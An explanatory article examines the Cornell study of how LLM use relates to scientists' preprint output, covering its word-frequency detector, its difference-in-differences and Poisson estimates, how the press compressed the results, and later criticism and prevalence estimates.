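# The Cornell study of AI and scientific papers: output, quality and the evidence since

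## What did the Cornell study report?

Since late 2022, scientists have been able to write parts of their papers with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in response to instructions. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT. The Cornell study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), examined how scientists used LLMs by following authors on three public archives of papers. It reported that authors who began writing with LLMs then posted roughly a third to 60% more papers, compared with colleagues who showed no sign of using them. It also reported that elaborate prose no longer went with good work in AI-assisted papers. The press covered the output figure most widely, and it is also the one that economists have since criticized.

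### Preprints, peer review and ChatGPT

Scientists normally submit a finished manuscript to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. An editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to read it. They often ask for changes before advising whether to accept it. This process, called peer review, can take many months, and many scientists don't wait for it. They first post the manuscript as a preprint on a public server, where anyone can read it. The servers do little vetting. On arXiv, a moderator only takes a quick look, according to Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026). Preprints are useful for counting what scientists produce because they appear early and include work that journals later reject.

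The servers in the study cover mostly different fields. arXiv dates from 1991 and holds papers in mathematics, physics and computer science, along with some engineering, quantitative biology, statistics and economics. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute in New York State, started bioRxiv in 2013 for the life sciences. The Social Science Research Network, or SSRN, has hosted working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities since 1994.

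OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the vocabulary of papers shifted soon afterwards. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and Northwestern University analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words such as "delves" and "showcasing" had become much more common, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025). The shift is good evidence that many people were using LLMs, but it doesn't identify who they were, so it can't settle whether a given scientist produces more papers with an LLM than without one. To study that, the Cornell team needed a detector that could score individual abstracts for words typical of LLMs.

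### The paper and its data

Four of the six authors are at Cornell University: the doctoral students Keigo Kusumegi and Xinyu Yang, who contributed equally; Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv; and Yian Yin, whose group carried out the research. Mathijs de Vaan and Toby Stuart are at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley. *Science* published the study on 18 December 2025 as a four-page policy article with about seventy pages of supplementary material. Kusumegi and colleagues posted their own version on arXiv on 19 January 2026.

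The team collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, and the main results use about 1.5 million of them. They dropped arXiv papers in five core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research during these years would not be mistaken for an effect of AI tools. On SSRN, they kept only papers that authors had submitted directly, because manuscripts arriving through partner journals had inflated the archive.

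The output figures come from a narrower group again. Kusumegi and colleagues took authors with at least four works between 2018 and 2021 and counted what each of them posted every month from January 2022 to June 2024. A student who posted a first paper in 2023 with ChatGPT's help is therefore not in the count, and nor is anyone else who turned up on these servers only after ChatGPT did. The "scientists" of the headlines are people who already had a record of posting. (The supplement elsewhere puts this panel at 505,350 researchers. The author counts below are the smaller ones printed with the results.)

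| Server | Preprints collected | Left after filtering | Authors followed | Rise in adopters' output, relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 859,000 | 109,965 | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 221,000 | 43,218 | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 394,000 | 15,370 | 59.8% |

The researchers used two other datasets for the questions about quality and reading. The first contains 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes referee reports even for papers it rejects, which is rare. Submissions were due by September 2023, so this was the conference's first round since ChatGPT's release. The second is a log of 246 million visits to arXiv papers in the first 25 weeks of 2023, taken from arXiv's own web records. Each entry shows which site the reader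 came from.

### The findings

The team counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract the detector flagged. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change over the same period among authors who never had a flagged paper. Adopters' output increased relative to that of the other authors on all three servers, by the percentages in the table. The relative increase was largest for authors whose names and institutions suggested that English was not their first language. Across servers and groups, the estimates range from 23.7% to 89.3%. Kusumegi and colleagues had predicted a rise, reasoning that writing is slow, especially in a foreign language, and that LLMs make it faster.

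The study also examined what readers can infer from good prose. In the American Institute of Chemical Engineers report *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), de Vaan explained that poor writing tends to accompany poorer research in papers that people write themselves. The relationship was reversed in AI-assisted papers, which were less likely to have appeared in a journal or conference the longer the words and sentences in their abstracts were.

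The study also examined what scientists read and cite. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Readers who came to arXiv from Bing then began to open more books and slightly newer papers, compared with readers who came from Google. Adopters' reference lists also shifted toward books and newer papers. The team took this as a sign that LLMs lead people to a wider range of earlier work, contrary to the common worry that they would steer everyone to the same famous papers.

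### What the headlines compress

The day after publication, a local news item from the region around Cornell, *AI floods science with more papers* (2025), put the increase at "up to 50%". That is wrong as a maximum, since the increase was above 50% on two of the three servers. It is defensible as an average if the servers count equally, because the mean of the three figures is 49.6%. Weighting each server by its number of authors lowers the mean to about 43%, because arXiv has about two-thirds of the authors and the smallest effect. Neither average appears in the paper, and there is no strong reason to use one, because the servers differ in their subjects and in how completely the team could collect from them.

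Cornell's press release, *AI gives scientists a boost* (2025), was closer, with "about one-third more" for arXiv and more than 50% for the other two. Gizmodo reported only the arXiv result, as 33%. That figure is probably the 36.2% rounded to a third and then converted back to a percentage.

The study's 36.2% figure compares the change in LLM users' output with the change in non-users' output. The press release says that LLM users posted a third more papers than non-users, which sounds like a comparison of two totals. Suppose LLM users go from 200 preprints a month to 218, while non-users go from 100 to 80. The LLM users now post almost three times as much as the non-users, and 9% more than they did before, but the study's method would give a gain of 36%, because 1.09 divided by 0.8 is about 1.36. Reading 36.2% as the rise in a typical LLM user's own output assumes that non-users' output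 stayed flat.

"AI-written" is also a broad term. The study counted an arXiv, bioRxiv or SSRN paper as AI-assisted when the detector estimated that AI had written or altered more than a tenth of the sentences in its abstract. This group includes both people who had ChatGPT smooth two sentences and people who had it draft the whole paper.

On quality, Min wrote in a Euronews report, *Scientists are publishing more than ever with AI*, that many AI-written papers "are less likely to pass peer review". That claim rests on a comparison among AI-assisted papers, between those with more and less complicated prose. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers as a whole fare worse than the rest, though most readers will take Min's sentence to mean that.

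The team used two indirect measures of quality and did not reread the papers to judge the science. For preprints posted since the start of 2023, they checked OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, to see whether a journal or conference had published the paper by mid-2024. This is a rough test because even the oldest of these preprints had only eighteen months to get through peer review, and the catalogue misses some publications. When the team checked by hand 50 SSRN preprints with no match, they found that 5 had been published. The second measure is the score that ICLR's referees gave each submission, from 1 for a strong reject to 10 for a strong accept. This is better evidence because the referees read the submissions, though it covers only one conference in one field. The two measures agree, which makes the findings somewhat more credible. But both measure how papers fared with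 referees and editors, and a sound but dull paper can fare badly with them.

The press presented the findings as causal, and the paper's own wording made that easy to do. Cornell's press office and Min both wrote that LLMs boost paper production. Near its end, the press release cautions that the findings are purely observational and adds that the researchers hope to run an experiment that randomly assigns LLMs to scientists. Min's report has no such caution. Kusumegi and colleagues usually write that LLM use is "associated with" higher output, and in the arXiv version they state that "we do not provide causal identification". In *Science* they say more softly that a causal reading needs assumptions that are "difficult to satisfy". Yet in both versions they also write that the use of LLMs "accelerates manuscript output", and they refer throughout to "productivity effects".

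The phrase "AI slop" comes from the press office and doesn't appear in the paper. In the body of the *Science* article, the researchers warned that superficially convincing work *could* saturate the literature. But in the abstract of their arXiv version, they wrote that LLM use was already "leading to an influx" of complex but underwhelming manuscripts. The data support the warning better than the claim of an influx, because the team never measured how many weak papers there were before LLMs.

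### Old models and a disputed result

The AI-assisted papers in the study date from ChatGPT's first nineteen months. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came later, as did research agents that search, read and draft with little supervision. Kusumegi and colleagues thought LLMs had affected science mostly as writing aids up to mid-2024. They expected later systems to have much larger effects, and said some of the patterns they had found might reverse. The study's percentages apply to people polishing and drafting text with the tools of 2023 and early 2024, and are not estimates for the tools scientists have now.

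The rise in output is also in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the team's way of dating adoption can produce such a rise even where AI has no effect. Université Paris-Saclay has since announced that the criticism was published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The team replied in August 2026 in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They conceded that the distortion is real but argued that it is too small to account for what they saw. They now defend the existence and direction of the association, but not any particular size.

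## How did the researchers tell which papers were written with AI?

Kusumegi and colleagues built their detector on a method from a mostly Stanford University team for estimating how much LLM text a large collection of documents contains. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1.1 million papers. The Cornell team used it to score abstracts one at a time, which is harder.

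### Building the detector

From each preprint server, the team randomly drew 2,000 papers a month from January to October 2022, or 20,000 per server. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so they treated these abstracts as human writing. They then used GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models that ChatGPT's website mostly ran on in its first year, to rewrite each one. Each rewrite covers the same research as its original, so differences in wording between the two sets should come from style, not subject matter.

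Next they worked out how often each word appears in each set. Some words are much more common in one set than in the other. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) describes a similar exercise with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, in which "notably" was roughly 60 times as likely to appear in the rewrites as in the originals. For most words the difference is far smaller, but the detector adds up the evidence from all the words a sentence contains and all those it lacks.

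To write this down, let *t* stand for a word, *p*ₜ for the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and *q*ₜ for the fraction of LLM sentences that do. The probability of a sentence X under the human frequencies, P(X), is a long product: *p*ₜ for every vocabulary word in the sentence, times 1 − *p*ₜ for every vocabulary word missing from it. Q(X) is the same product with *q*ₜ in place of *p*ₜ. The detector treats an abstract as a mixture, in which a share α of the sentences follows the LLM frequencies and the rest follow the human ones. The probability of any one sentence is then

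(1 − α) · P(X) + α · Q(X)

For an abstract with N sentences, X₁ to X_N, the AI share is the value of α between 0 and 1 that maximizes

log[(1 − α) · P(X₁) + α · Q(X₁)] + … + log[(1 − α) · P(X_N) + α · Q(X_N)]

The formula finds the share that makes the whole abstract most probable. The logarithms only turn a product into a sum. The formula ignores word order and treats words as independent, which they aren't. For example, an author who often uses "notably" may also often use "highlighting", and the detector will then count one habit twice.

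### A worked example

Suppose an abstract has eight sentences. Each AI-sounding sentence is 5 times more likely under the LLM frequencies than under the human ones, and each of the others is 5 times more likely under the human ones. Dividing every term by P(X) leaves 1 + 4α for an AI-sounding sentence and 1 − 0.8α for any other, and doesn't change which α fits best.

With one AI-sounding sentence, the quantity to maximize is (1 + 4α)(1 − 0.8α)⁷. It falls as α rises from 0, so the best-fitting share is 0. With two, it is (1 + 4α)²(1 − 0.8α)⁶, which peaks at α = 0.125. That is above the study's threshold of 0.1, so the paper counts as LLM-assisted.

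Two of the eight sentences, or a quarter, sound like AI, but the estimated share written by AI is only an eighth because people write AI-sounding sentences too. The 5-to-1 odds in this example imply that one human sentence in six sounds like AI, so a human author would write 1.3 of them per abstract on average, slightly fewer than the two here.

But an abstract can also reach two by chance. In this example, about 40% of entirely human abstracts would have two or more AI-sounding sentences and cross the threshold. The real detector must do better than that, because it flagged only 14.7% of papers, according to Kusumegi and colleagues' 2026 reply to critics. Still, the example shows that an abstract contains so little text that a single sentence can decide whether the study counts someone as an LLM user.

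### Where the threshold came from

The team chose a cutoff based on the distribution of AI shares in papers posted after ChatGPT's release, because they had no collection of papers with known LLM use. The distribution had two humps, one near 0 and another well above it. They put the cutoff about one standard deviation below the average of the upper hump, which gave 0.1 for the three preprint servers and 0.15 for the ICLR conference submissions. They acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for choosing a cutoff.

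They also compared the scores with those of papers from 2022. Scores below about 0.1 had become rarer since then and scores above it more common, which the team took as a good reason to set the threshold there. The choice is sensible, but a score right at the threshold is as common after ChatGPT as before. If human writing hadn't changed in the meantime, an abstract with that score is no more likely to be LLM-assisted than one picked at random from the same months. The likelihood increases only as scores rise above the threshold. Papers just above it are therefore a mix of LLM-assisted and unassisted work, yet the main analysis counts them the same as papers scoring 0.9.

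A stricter cutoff removes many doubtful cases, but also some papers that were written with AI. At a cutoff of 0.5, the flagged share drops from 14.7% to 5.4%, and the estimated rise in output shrinks too.

### Checks against other detectors

The team compared their scores with those from other methods, and with those from their own method run on different text or trained on a different LLM. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

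| AI share in abstracts compared with | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 0.64 | – | – |
| The Biber method, which uses many features of language | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| AI share in the same papers' introductions | 0.59 | 0.45 | – |
| Detector retrained on an older GPT-3.5 model | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Detector retrained on Llama 2, a model from Meta | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

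The GPTZero result is the most encouraging. The team used a random sample of 1,000 arXiv papers for each month of 2023 and 1,500 for each month of the first half of 2024. Papers above the 0.1 threshold were about 12 times as likely as the others to get an AI probability over one half from GPTZero. The team didn't use GPTZero for the whole study because scoring the arXiv abstracts alone would have cost more than $10,000, and because its results had shifted noticeably over a few months.

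Agreement with the Biber method is much weaker. To find out why, the team made test samples with known proportions of human and LLM text. Both GPTZero and the Biber method caught only the samples with the most LLM text, and a method that misses light use will disagree with one that detects it. That explains some of the gap, but the correlation on bioRxiv is only 0.15, which means the two methods barely agree on which biology papers had AI help.

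Introductions from about 218,000 arXiv papers and 147,000 bioRxiv papers scored lower than the abstracts. The team concluded that LLM use is easiest to detect in abstracts and that an abstract is a meaningful guide to the rest of a paper. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.45, so an abstract is a rough guide.

The team retrained its detector using two other LLMs and had to raise the cutoff to 0.3 for both, but the study's main findings stayed qualitatively similar. Scores from two versions of GPT-3.5 correlated no better than those from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the maker of the LLM seems to matter little. But a given abstract's score can change a good deal whichever model does the rewriting, so an AI share of 0.2 is only a rough estimate.

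Renault and colleagues had to build their own version of the detector because neither the Cornell prompt nor the exact training sample is public. They trained it on 20,000 new pairs of abstracts and got an output curve with the same broad shape. Their detector also flagged some papers from before ChatGPT, though at a lower rate, and those flags are almost certainly errors.

In these checks, the true LLM use is known only for the test samples that the team mixed themselves. Detectors that share a weakness will make the same errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

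### Counting AI use versus labelling an author

The Stanford method is quite accurate at estimating the share of LLM-written sentences in a large collection of text. Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures of human and LLM sentences in which the LLM share ranged from 0% to 25%, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true figure. Each test used 30,000 sentences, though, and an abstract has perhaps eight, so these results don't show that the method can judge a single abstract.

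Errors also matter less in a large collection, because researchers can measure and subtract them. In November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the method put the AI share of sentences in computer science abstracts at 2.4%, which is a false alarm rate. When the estimate reached 22.5% in September 2024, subtracting the false alarms left about 20%. This correction doesn't work for a single paper, because the rate doesn't show which papers are false alarms. Liang and colleagues call detecting LLM text in individual documents "a complex and unresolved task".

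The Cornell output analysis still depends on the labels given to individual papers. A scientist who never used ChatGPT but posted ten papers had ten chances of being wrongly flagged, and one flagged paper was enough to count them as an adopter.

The method probably often misses LLM use too. It can miss authors who heavily rework an LLM's draft, or who use one only for the discussion section or for code. It can also miss those who use one only to proofread, since Liang and colleagues found that LLM proofreading raised the estimated AI share by only about one percentage point. These authors can end up in the comparison group of supposed non-users.

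The study also counted every co-author of a flagged paper as an adopter, including people who may not have worked on the text. Some bioRxiv papers state who did what, and among those with ten authors, an average of 5.76 had a main part in the writing. The team repeated the bioRxiv output analysis counting only these main writers as adopters and found a similar pattern. This helps, but it doesn't identify which of the writers used the LLM.

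Kusumegi and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs differ much less from one another than from human writers, which is reassuring for a study that stops in June 2024. The same detector would be less reliable on newer papers, because authors learn which words give them away. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tracked 38 words that LLMs favor. LLM-assisted astronomy papers used these words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023, but at only 1.5 times by 2026. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell back towards its old level, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's vocabulary would miss more LLM use each year and could make it look as if scientists were giving up the tools.

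### Writing styles that resemble AI text

Some people wrote like ChatGPT before there was a ChatGPT. If their styles cluster by country or discipline, the detector's errors will cluster too.

Wu and Yao tested for this by running the same kind of estimator on journal articles from 2021, when the true AI share was essentially zero. They sorted the articles into 234 groups by country and field, and trained the estimator on 2020 abstracts pooled from all the groups. The false AI share averaged 4.4% but varied widely. It was between 0% and about 1% for countries such as Russia, and 9% for the United States and other mainly English-speaking countries. By field, it was under 1% in mathematics and the physical sciences, but 17% both in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education.

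When Wu and Yao trained a separate estimator for each group, the average stayed about the same and the spread between groups fell by more than two-thirds. On papers from 2025, the pooled version overstated AI use compared with the group-by-group version most in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, and understated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. Wu and Yao don't consider the group-by-group version free of bias, so the direction of these errors is more reliable than their exact size.

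Earlier research on AI detectors found the reverse, that they wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by native speakers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) looked at this in *Style as a Confound*, using records from Wordvice, an English editing company where one of the three researchers works. They had 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and as revised by a human editor. On the originals from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing alone raised the false alarm rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

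Park and colleagues didn't test the Cornell detector, and they used the 13 detectors without tuning them for academic prose. But their results help explain the contradiction, because detectors respond to different cues. Some respond to predictable wording, which is common in cautious second-language prose. A method based on word frequencies responds to the polished connecting vocabulary that LLMs share with fluent academic English. A detector can therefore be biased against either group, and finding out which requires testing it.

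The Cornell team trained a separate detector for each server, which should remove most of the difference between fields as far apart as biology and law. This doesn't correct for differences between mathematics and economics within arXiv, or between countries on any server. Wu and Yao didn't reanalyze the Cornell data, so nobody knows how large the problem is there. If the pattern they found also holds in the Cornell data, the team mistook more non-users for users in the United States and Britain than in Japan or Russia.

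### How common is AI-assisted writing now?

To estimate how many papers involve an LLM, researchers have to assume how scientists would be writing if LLMs didn't exist. Their estimates also depend on whether they count sentences, abstracts or full papers, which give very different numbers.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Preprints above the 0.1 threshold | January 2023 to June 2024 | 14.7% |
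| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | 2025 | 54% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | First half of 2026 | 87% |

The newest biomedical figures are just as high. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 had LLM help. The sample was 1.2 million open-access papers. For 2023 as a whole, the estimates were 9% and 19%, using the same method.

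Holzwarth and colleagues extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 forward and measured how far actual use exceeded it. On the old trend, for example, 33% of biomedical abstracts should have contained the word "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, and 17 divided by 67 is about 25%. Judging by this word alone, at least a quarter of abstracts had LLM help. Combining many words raises that minimum, which should bring it close to the true figure. The researchers avoided having an LLM rewrite any text because the choice of model and prompt can change the estimate substantially. Two groups that did use rewrites examined the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and reached estimates of 35% and 18%.

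The method can overestimate LLM use in full papers, as Saad and Ting found when they tried it on astronomy. Words that LLMs favor gave an estimate of 47% for 2025, but neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature" gave 51%, when they should have given zero. Astronomy papers have become longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The biomedical figure of 89% may be inflated for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on random passages of 255 words, which removes the effect of length, and got 67% for abstracts and 68% for discussion sections in December 2025. Two-thirds is the safer estimate, though the share of papers with LLM text somewhere in them is presumably higher. The two-thirds estimate also fits with a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of the researchers who responded in mid-2025 said they used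 LLMs for help with writing.

Saad and Ting avoided the length problem by counting LLM-favored words relative to the amount of text. They learned what LLM-assisted astronomy prose looks like from 392 papers that disclosed LLM use. Their estimate of 54% for 2025 uses the most cautious of three assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed without LLMs, and the least cautious gives about 80%. None of the variants they tried gave an estimate below 36%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclose LLM use, or about one for every 66 that show signs of it.

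LLM use differs greatly between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 were LLM-assisted, compared with 82% from China and 28% from Britain. They compared each country's papers with that country's own earlier writing, so the bias that Wu and Yao found should affect these figures less. That bias may have hidden part of the gap in other studies, because a detector that uses one baseline for all countries overstates LLM use in English-speaking ones.

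All of these estimates include light use. An astronomer who used ChatGPT only to fix the grammar in one section counts in the 87% if the wording shows it. Figures this high would still make the Cornell study hard to repeat today, because it needs a comparison group of scientists who write without an LLM. Most scientists could serve as that group in 2023, but by 2026 those who qualify are a small minority, at least in astronomy and biomedicine, and they probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

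## How large was the measured rise in output?

The Cornell team compared changes in output, not totals, because early users of a new tool may have been posting more papers than their colleagues all along.

### Comparing one change with another

Suppose Ana posts 6 papers in 2022, starts using ChatGPT that winter and posts 7 in 2023. Ben never uses it and goes from 3 papers to 2. Comparing their 2023 totals would attribute 5 extra papers to ChatGPT, although Ana was already 3 ahead in 2022. Ana's output rose by 1 paper, but whatever reduced Ben's output may have held hers back too. Difference-in-differences subtracts Ben's change from Ana's, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2 extra papers.

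The method assumes that without ChatGPT, Ana's output would have changed as Ben's did. Economists call this parallel trends. The assumption is unreliable for two people, since Ben may have had a bad year. Across thousands of authors, such chance differences average out, but lasting differences between the people in the two groups do not.

"Changed as Ben's did" can also mean either an absolute or a proportional change. If Ana would have lost one paper, as Ben did, she would have posted 5, and her gain is 2 papers. If she would have lost a third of her output, as he also did, she would have posted 4, and her gain is 3 papers, or 75%. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) warn in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that if trends are parallel in proportional terms, they can't be parallel in absolute terms. The Cornell team used the proportional version for the published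 percentages and the absolute version as a check, and the two give noticeably different results.

### Who was in the comparison

The panel covers 30 months of output by authors with at least four works from 2018 to 2021. The team identified arXiv authors by name alone. About a quarter of arXiv's author records give only initials for the first name, so two people called J. Wang can be counted as one unusually productive author. When the team reran the arXiv analysis using OpenAlex's identifiers and only authors with full names, it found a smaller rise in output. The team suspects that OpenAlex also combines different people under one identifier.

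The size of the panel is unclear. In the supplement, Kusumegi and colleagues describe 505,350 researchers: 302,474 on arXiv, 183,255 on bioRxiv and 19,621 on SSRN. But they base the output figures on 168,553 researchers and don't explain the difference. The larger number probably includes people who don't meet the four-paper rule. If it didn't, a quarter of bioRxiv's 730,000 authors would have posted at least four papers in four years, which is hard to believe. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv panel from public records and counted about 100,000 authors, which fits the smaller total better than the supplement's 302,474 does.

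The team assumed that adopters kept using LLMs after the month of their first flagged paper, whether or not the detector flagged their later papers. Non-adopters have no such month, so the team gave each of them a random date between January 2023 and June 2024. The team could then compare each month's adopters with the non-adopters whose random date fell in the same month. This approach, which economists call a stacked design, avoids using early adopters as the comparison group for late adopters.

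### The regression

The team estimated the rise with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. In simplified form it is

log(expected papers by author *i* in month *t*) = *a*ᵢ + *m*ₜ + *b*ₖ + γ · (1 for an adopter after adoption, otherwise 0)

The author effect, *a*ᵢ, absorbs anything about a person that stays the same over the thirty months, such as a habit of writing many short papers. The month effect, *m*ₜ, absorbs anything that affects everyone equally in a given month, such as a summer lull. The term *b*ₖ absorbs any pattern, real or random, that both groups share *k* months before or after their dates. The remaining term, γ, is the adopters' additional change.

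A Poisson model suits these data because most of the monthly counts are zero. The arXiv authors averaged 2.38 papers in 2022, or about 0.2 a month. If papers arrived at random at that rate, an author would post nothing in about 82% of months. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but the model uses the logarithm of the *expected* number of papers, which is always above zero.

The team left the month of adoption out of the average. By definition, an adopter posted at least one paper that month, while most authors post nothing in a typical month, so including it would have inflated the measured rise. The later dispute with Renault and colleagues is about whether leaving out that one month is enough to remove the problem.

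### Following the change month by month

An average over the whole period can hide effects that change over time. Abadie and colleagues give an example from American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Ordinary difference-in-differences shows almost no effect on divorce (0.22 fewer divorces a year per thousand people, with a standard error of 0.16) because an early increase and a later decrease nearly cancelled out. Their year-by-year estimates show about 0.3 more divorces per thousand for the first seven years, then a fall to about 0.4 fewer than there would otherwise have been.

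This year-by-year version is an event study. Researchers pick a reference period, usually the one just before the event, and estimate how much the gap between the groups in every other period differs from the gap in that one. If the two groups were already drifting apart before the event, the estimates for those earlier periods will differ from zero, and the assumption of parallel trends becomes doubtful.

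For arXiv, the Cornell event study runs from a year before adoption to about a year and a half after, with the month before adoption as the reference. The data end in June 2024, so the later estimates depend on fewer and fewer people. Someone who adopted in January 2023 has 17 later months of data, and someone who adopted in January 2024 has five. The estimate for month 17 comes entirely from authors whose first flagged paper appeared within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and they may differ from later adopters. Authors first flagged in June 2024 contribute nothing to the average rise, because the team left out the month of adoption.

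### The rise in percentages and in papers

Most scientists post few papers, so even a large published increase can mean few extra papers. The team also ran a linear model, which compares changes in the number of papers by subtraction. It estimates less than one extra paper a year per scientist on every server.

| Server | Average papers per author, 2022 | Extra papers a year (linear model) | Extra papers as a share of the 2022 average | Published rise (Poisson model) |
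|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2.38 | 0.83 | 35% | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 1.65 | 0.66 | 40% | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 1.83 | 0.55 | 30% | 59.8% |

An increase of 0.83 papers a year means that an arXiv author posts one more paper about every fourteen months. An SSRN author posts one more about every twenty-two months. The servers' order is reversed when the rise is measured in papers instead of percentages, with arXiv having the smallest percentage rise but the largest rise in papers.

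The two models give similar figures for arXiv, but for SSRN the Poisson figure is twice the linear one. A fall in non-adopters' output could explain the gap, just as Ben's fall made Ana's gain look proportionally larger. Such a fall is likely, because panel members had to be active from 2018 to 2021, and some will have slowed down, changed jobs or retired since. Another reason the percentages in the fourth column are rough is that they are based on 2022 averages for the whole panel. Adopters probably posted more than average, because each additional paper gave the detector another chance to flag them. If so, the extra papers would be less than 30% to 40% of the adopters' own earlier output.

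The team credited every paper in full to each of its authors, so one new preprint by five members of the panel adds one to the count of all five. Output per author can therefore rise without an increase in the total number of papers. The team repeated the analysis twice, once splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors and once counting only papers on which someone was first or last author. They describe both sets of results as highly consistent with the original ones, so the rise is unlikely to have come only from people adding their names to bigger teams.

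### Are the published percentages really percentages?

The γ in a Poisson regression is a difference between logarithms, so it has to be converted to give a percentage rise. The rise is *e* (about 2.718) to the power γ, minus 1. When γ is small, the two are nearly equal. A coefficient of 0.05, for example, means a rise of 5.1%. The gap widens quickly as γ gets larger.

In a table of the supplement, Kusumegi and colleagues list the three main results as 0.362, 0.529 and 0.598, and in the article they call 36.2%, 52.9% and 59.8% "estimated coefficients". If the decimals are values of γ, someone moved the decimal point when they should have exponentiated, and the study's own model implies much bigger rises:

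- 44% on arXiv instead of 36.2%
- 70% on bioRxiv instead of 52.9%
- 82% on SSRN instead of 59.8%

There is some evidence for this reading. When Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis, their monthly coefficients after adoption averaged 0.36 before any conversion to percentages, which is almost exactly the published number. But the match could be a coincidence, because their method differed. They averaged separate monthly estimates, each measured against the single month before adoption, while the Cornell figure compares the whole period after adoption with the whole period before. They also used a slightly different detector.

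On the other side, the team's table is titled "Estimated productivity boosts", and a boost of 36.2% written as a decimal is also 0.362. The linear result for arXiv, 35%, is closer to 36.2% than to 44%, but the two models measure different things, so this is weak evidence. The article and supplement don't settle the question, but the team has posted its code and a version of the data, which should show whether it made the conversion. For now, the published percentages could be understating the model's estimates, by a little on arXiv and by a lot on SSRN. The estimates below are in decimals, as the team printed them, because the same doubt applies to all of them.

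### How far the estimates move

The choice of detection threshold matters a great deal, especially on bioRxiv. The team tried AI shares from 0.05 to 0.5.

| Server | Threshold 0.05 | 0.1 (main analysis) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, with doubtful authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.297 | 0.201 | 0.375 |
| bioRxiv | 0.598 | 0.529 | 0.417 | 0.330 | 0.158 | 0.637 |
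| SSRN | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.564 | 0.532 | 0.425 | 0.719 |

At the strictest threshold, the bioRxiv estimate is less than a third of the published one, even though papers that score above 0.5 are the surest cases of AI use. The team's explanation is that a strict threshold puts lighter users in the comparison group. If LLMs also raise those people's output, the two groups become more alike and the estimated gap shrinks.

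The analysis in the last column tests this by counting authors as adopters only if their first paper to score above 0.1 also scored above 0.5, and as non-adopters only if none of their papers scored above 0.1. The estimates rose again on all three servers and exceeded the original ones, so the authors with scores in between do account for the decline. They may have been light users of LLMs, but they could also be people who posted so many papers that the detector eventually flagged one by mistake. Removing such prolific authors from the comparison group would also widen the gap.

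At high thresholds, output also begins to rise before the first flagged paper. The same early rise appears on bioRxiv and SSRN when the team uses the Biber method to detect AI text. The team takes this as a sign that these stricter tests miss people's first use of an LLM and date adoption too late. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if scientists whose output was already growing were more likely to become adopters.

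Other changes move the arXiv estimate less:

- **AI papers.** Putting back the papers in core AI subfields raises it from 0.362 to 0.476, so leaving them out was the cautious choice.
- **Experience.** The team split authors by how much they had posted from 2018 to 2021. The estimate is 0.444 for the less experienced half and 0.339 for the more experienced half. On bioRxiv (0.570 and 0.520) and SSRN (0.631 and 0.600) the gaps are small enough to be chance.
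- **Field.** Estimates are positive in 138 of 148 arXiv fields and in all 86 fields with at least 200 authors, so a few fast-growing subjects can't be responsible for the result.

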